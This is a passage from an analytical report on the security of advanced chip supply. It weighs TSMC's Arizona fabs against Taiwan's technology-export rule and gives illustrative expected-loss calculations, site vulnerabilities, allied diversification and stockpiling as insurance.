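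Lin's example suggests they might. He spoke of processes TSMC has developed, which could include some still years from volume production. The 1.4-nanometre process he mentioned is also only one step beyond 1.6, so the required gap may be closer to one generation than two. This flexibility will matter more later, because the four fabs in TSMC's July announcement are for 2-nanometre and more advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026).

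It is hard to tell whether the principle has ever delayed a fab. A new generation arrives every two to three years, so a strict two-generation rule would keep Arizona four to six years behind. TSMC's plans imply gaps of about three to five years for N3 and N2, but the company usually launches each process near its research teams, which would produce a long gap even without a rule.

The law behind the principle is also unfinished. Article 22 of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) requires companies to get approval for certain foreign investments. The ministry may refuse an investment that affects national security or harms the economy, and in serious cases it may order a company to withdraw one it has already made. But the legislature left the starting date to the cabinet, which had not set one as of Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). For now,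 older rules require approval for foreign investments above NT$1.5 billion (about US$47 million), a sum that any leading-edge fab far exceeds.

Nenni's *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead* reports that fines under the new article are up to NT$1 million (about US$31,000) per violation. A fine that small would not matter to TSMC. An order to leave Phoenix would be a serious threat, but Taiwan could hardly issue one without causing a crisis with the United States. The ministry's practical influence comes earlier, when TSMC still needs approval for a new process or fab.

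Lee (2025), in *Corporate Double Exposure*, warns that such laws can turn companies into instruments of state strategy and expose them to conflicting demands from home and abroad. TSMC already faces such conflicting demands on a large scale. The Commerce Department wants TSMC's newest processes in Arizona, the Taiwanese cabinet wants them in Taiwan, and each government has power over plants that the company cannot do without.

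### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit?

If the silicon shield works, moving fabs has a cost as well as a benefit. The United States would lose fewer chips in a conflict over Taiwan, but the conflict would become more likely. The simplest way to compare the two is:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance of a disruption × share of supply lost

Suppose the chance is 2 per cent a year and Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the supply. The expected loss is 1.8 per cent of a year's supply (0.02 × 0.90). Now suppose onshoring cuts Taiwan's share to 60 per cent:

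| Yearly chance after the move | Expected yearly loss | Change from 1.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6% | Two-thirds lower |
| 2% | 1.2% | One-third lower |
| 3% | 1.8% | None |
| 4% | 2.4% | One-third higher |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of a disruption. Whatever the starting chance, the move lowers the expected loss only if the yearly chance rises by less than half (90 ÷ 60 = 1.5). The first row shows what would happen if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick were right and American fabs made an attack less attractive.

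A cut from 90 to 60 per cent is much larger than anything now under construction would achieve. Arizona makes about 4 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers and might make 11 per cent in 2030, on the high estimate used earlier. If Taiwan made the rest, its share would fall from 96 to 89 per cent. An 8 per cent rise in the chance of a disruption (96 ÷ 89 = 1.08), from 2 per cent a year to about 2.16 per cent, would cancel the gain, and no analyst could detect so small a rise. The fall in Taiwan's share would probably have little effect on Beijing's calculations either, so both the benefit and the danger look small for this decade.

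The formula leaves out most of the harm of a war, including deaths. It treats a week-long stoppage the same as a year-long one. It also treats every lost chip as equally important, although buyers can cope with losing a tenth of their supply much better than with losing nine-tenths. It covers only disruptions in Taiwan, so any new risk in Arizona would have to be added separately.

For accelerators, the share used in the formula should be that of the scarcest production step, because a chip that lacks any step is useless. If 40 per cent of wafers but only 10 per cent of packaging came from outside Taiwan, a blockade would still stop 90 per cent of accelerators, and moving wafer production alone would not have reduced the loss. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, in 2028 at the earliest, most of the AI processors made in Phoenix would pile up there unpackaged during a blockade.

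After that, the share of wafers becomes misleading in the other direction, because AI processors need so few of them. Suppose the government ordered TSMC's first Arizona fab to make nothing but Blackwell processors. With 20,000 wafers a month and about 43 good dies on each, and two dies in every accelerator:

20,000 × 43 ÷ 2 = 430,000 accelerators a month

That is about 1.3 million accelerators a quarter, compared with the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. A fab with around 3 per cent of TSMC's advanced output could keep a large part of the AI industry supplied, at the expense of Apple and the fab's other customers. The change would take several months to work through the production line. The accelerators would also need 3.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a month, mostly from South Korea, whose ports would be close to the fighting. Packaging and memory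 plants would therefore do more to secure the supply of AI chips than another fab would.

### Weak points that Arizona keeps or adds

TSMC would run the fabs on both sides of the Pacific, so the concentration scores by firm would not change. Its engineers try to match each Arizona line to its counterpart in Taiwan, so a flaw in a process or in software can affect both. In August 2018, a computer virus spread through several of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs after staff connected a new machine without checking it, and full recovery took about three days. A few months later, a supplier's bad batch of a light-sensitive chemical ruined tens of thousands of wafers at one fab. Distance gives little protection against mistakes like these if the sites share networks or suppliers.

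Nobody has shown how long the Phoenix fabs could run if Taiwan were cut off. They could probably keep running their existing processes until they used up their stocks of parts and chemicals from Taiwan, but they would get no new processes.

The campus puts a lot of capacity in one place. Its fabs share a regional power grid and a city water system, so ten fabs there would be no safer from a regional blackout than one. This kind of failure happened in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, when the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab and two other nearby chipmakers during a winter storm. Samsung needed more than a month to return to normal production.

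Earthquakes are a much smaller risk in Phoenix than in Taiwan. The main hazards in Phoenix are extreme heat, which strains the grid, and drought on the Colorado River, which provides much of the city's water. Drought develops slowly enough for TSMC to prepare, and the company is building a plant to recycle about 90 per cent of its campus's water. A sudden power failure is more dangerous, because even a brief one can spoil wafers that have been in production for months. Amkor's packaging plant will be in the same metropolitan area, so a regional emergency could interrupt chipmaking and packaging at the same time.

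Onshoring does not change chipmakers' dependence on ASML. If a fire or an export ban stopped its deliveries, existing fabs could keep running until their spare parts ran out, but no company could equip a new leading-edge fab in any country. Building more fabs would even increase competition for ASML's machines.

The remaining weak point is the US government. It can already stop most foreign production of AI chips through its export rules, but onshoring removes a government that could object. If Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying European buyers from its fabs in Taiwan, Taipei could protest, delay or bargain on their behalf. If the chips came from Phoenix, US officials could hold them at the airport the same day.

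Such an order could be a mistake. If it lasted 19 days, like the June order against Anthropic's models, a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month would lose about 12,700 wafers, and would lose more while restarting. The order could also be hostile, for example if a president wanted to punish an ally in a trade dispute.

For buyers in Europe or Japan, full onshoring would replace the risk of a Chinese blockade with the risk that the United States decides to cut off supply. A US cutoff is probably more likely in any given year, but it would do much less damage because a president could quickly reverse the order and TSMC's fabs would still be intact. Few allied governments would be comfortable depending entirely on either Taiwan or the United States.

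Removing this weak point would also have a drawback for safety. Making it harder for an official to stop production by mistake would make it harder to stop production on purpose, an option Barnett wants governments to keep.

### Would several countries be safer than one?

The alternative to moving everything to the United States is to divide production among allies. Here are three simplified arrangements, with invented shares of the world's supply:

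| | Taiwan | United States | Japan | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated in Taiwan | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Full onshoring | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Spread among allies | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

If each place has a 2 per cent chance of a complete stoppage every year, the expected loss is 2 per cent of supply in all three cases. Spreading production makes some disruption more likely, because four places can fail instead of two. What it reduces is the chance of a disaster. In the first two arrangements, the world has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing more than half its supply. In the third, that takes failures in at least two places at once:

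0.02 × (1 − 0.98³) = about 0.12 per cent

This is the chance that Taiwan and at least one other place both fail. The only other way to lose more than half is for every place except Taiwan to fail, which is so unlikely that it hardly changes the result.

The true figure would be higher because the risks are connected. Japan is close to Taiwan and hosts American bases that China might attack in a war. Bloomberg Economics expects such a war to cost Japan 14.7 per cent of its GDP. Japan also has severe earthquakes, though they would rarely coincide with Taiwan's. Europe is much further from the danger. If TSMC ran all the sites with ASML's machines, a failure at either company could still affect them all.

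Little of this exists for AI chips yet. TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, makes chips on older processes, and the fab it is building with partners in Dresden is meant mainly to make chips for cars and industrial equipment. Japan's state-backed Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027 but has no record of doing so. Intel has an advanced fab in Ireland that mostly makes its own processors. None of these sites could replace TSMC's accelerator production in a crisis today.

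Forecasts for the car industry give an idea of how much diversification could help. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen at risk in 2026. They expect the number to fall to about 1 million by 2030 as advanced production expands in the United States and Europe. Many car chips, unlike AI accelerators, can be made by several companies using older processes, so accelerators would benefit more slowly.

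Each additional country would also need its own subsidies, engineers and suppliers, and several smaller clusters would be less efficient than one large one. Governments would be paying extra to protect against a supply disruption, as they do when they store oil.

More sites would also make oversight harder. Inspectors would need consent from Tokyo and from European governments as well as from Washington and Taipei, and officials would have to combine records kept under different laws. These countries might all accept inspections, so the extra visits are a smaller and less lasting problem than the spread of expertise. Thousands more engineers would learn to run leading-edge fabs, which could make it easier for other countries to start their own. But no single government could falsify the production records for the whole supply, and each host country would have some say in how the chips were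 used.

Stockpiles would provide insurance sooner than fabs, because a government could start one with the next shipment. They would help most if they held memory, spare parts and chemicals, since finished accelerators lose value with every new generation. Barnett warns that governments expecting a future ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips to keep some outside any monitoring. A rival would have trouble telling that kind of stockpile from a reserve of accelerators meant for a blockade, unless the owner declared the reserve and let inspectors count it.
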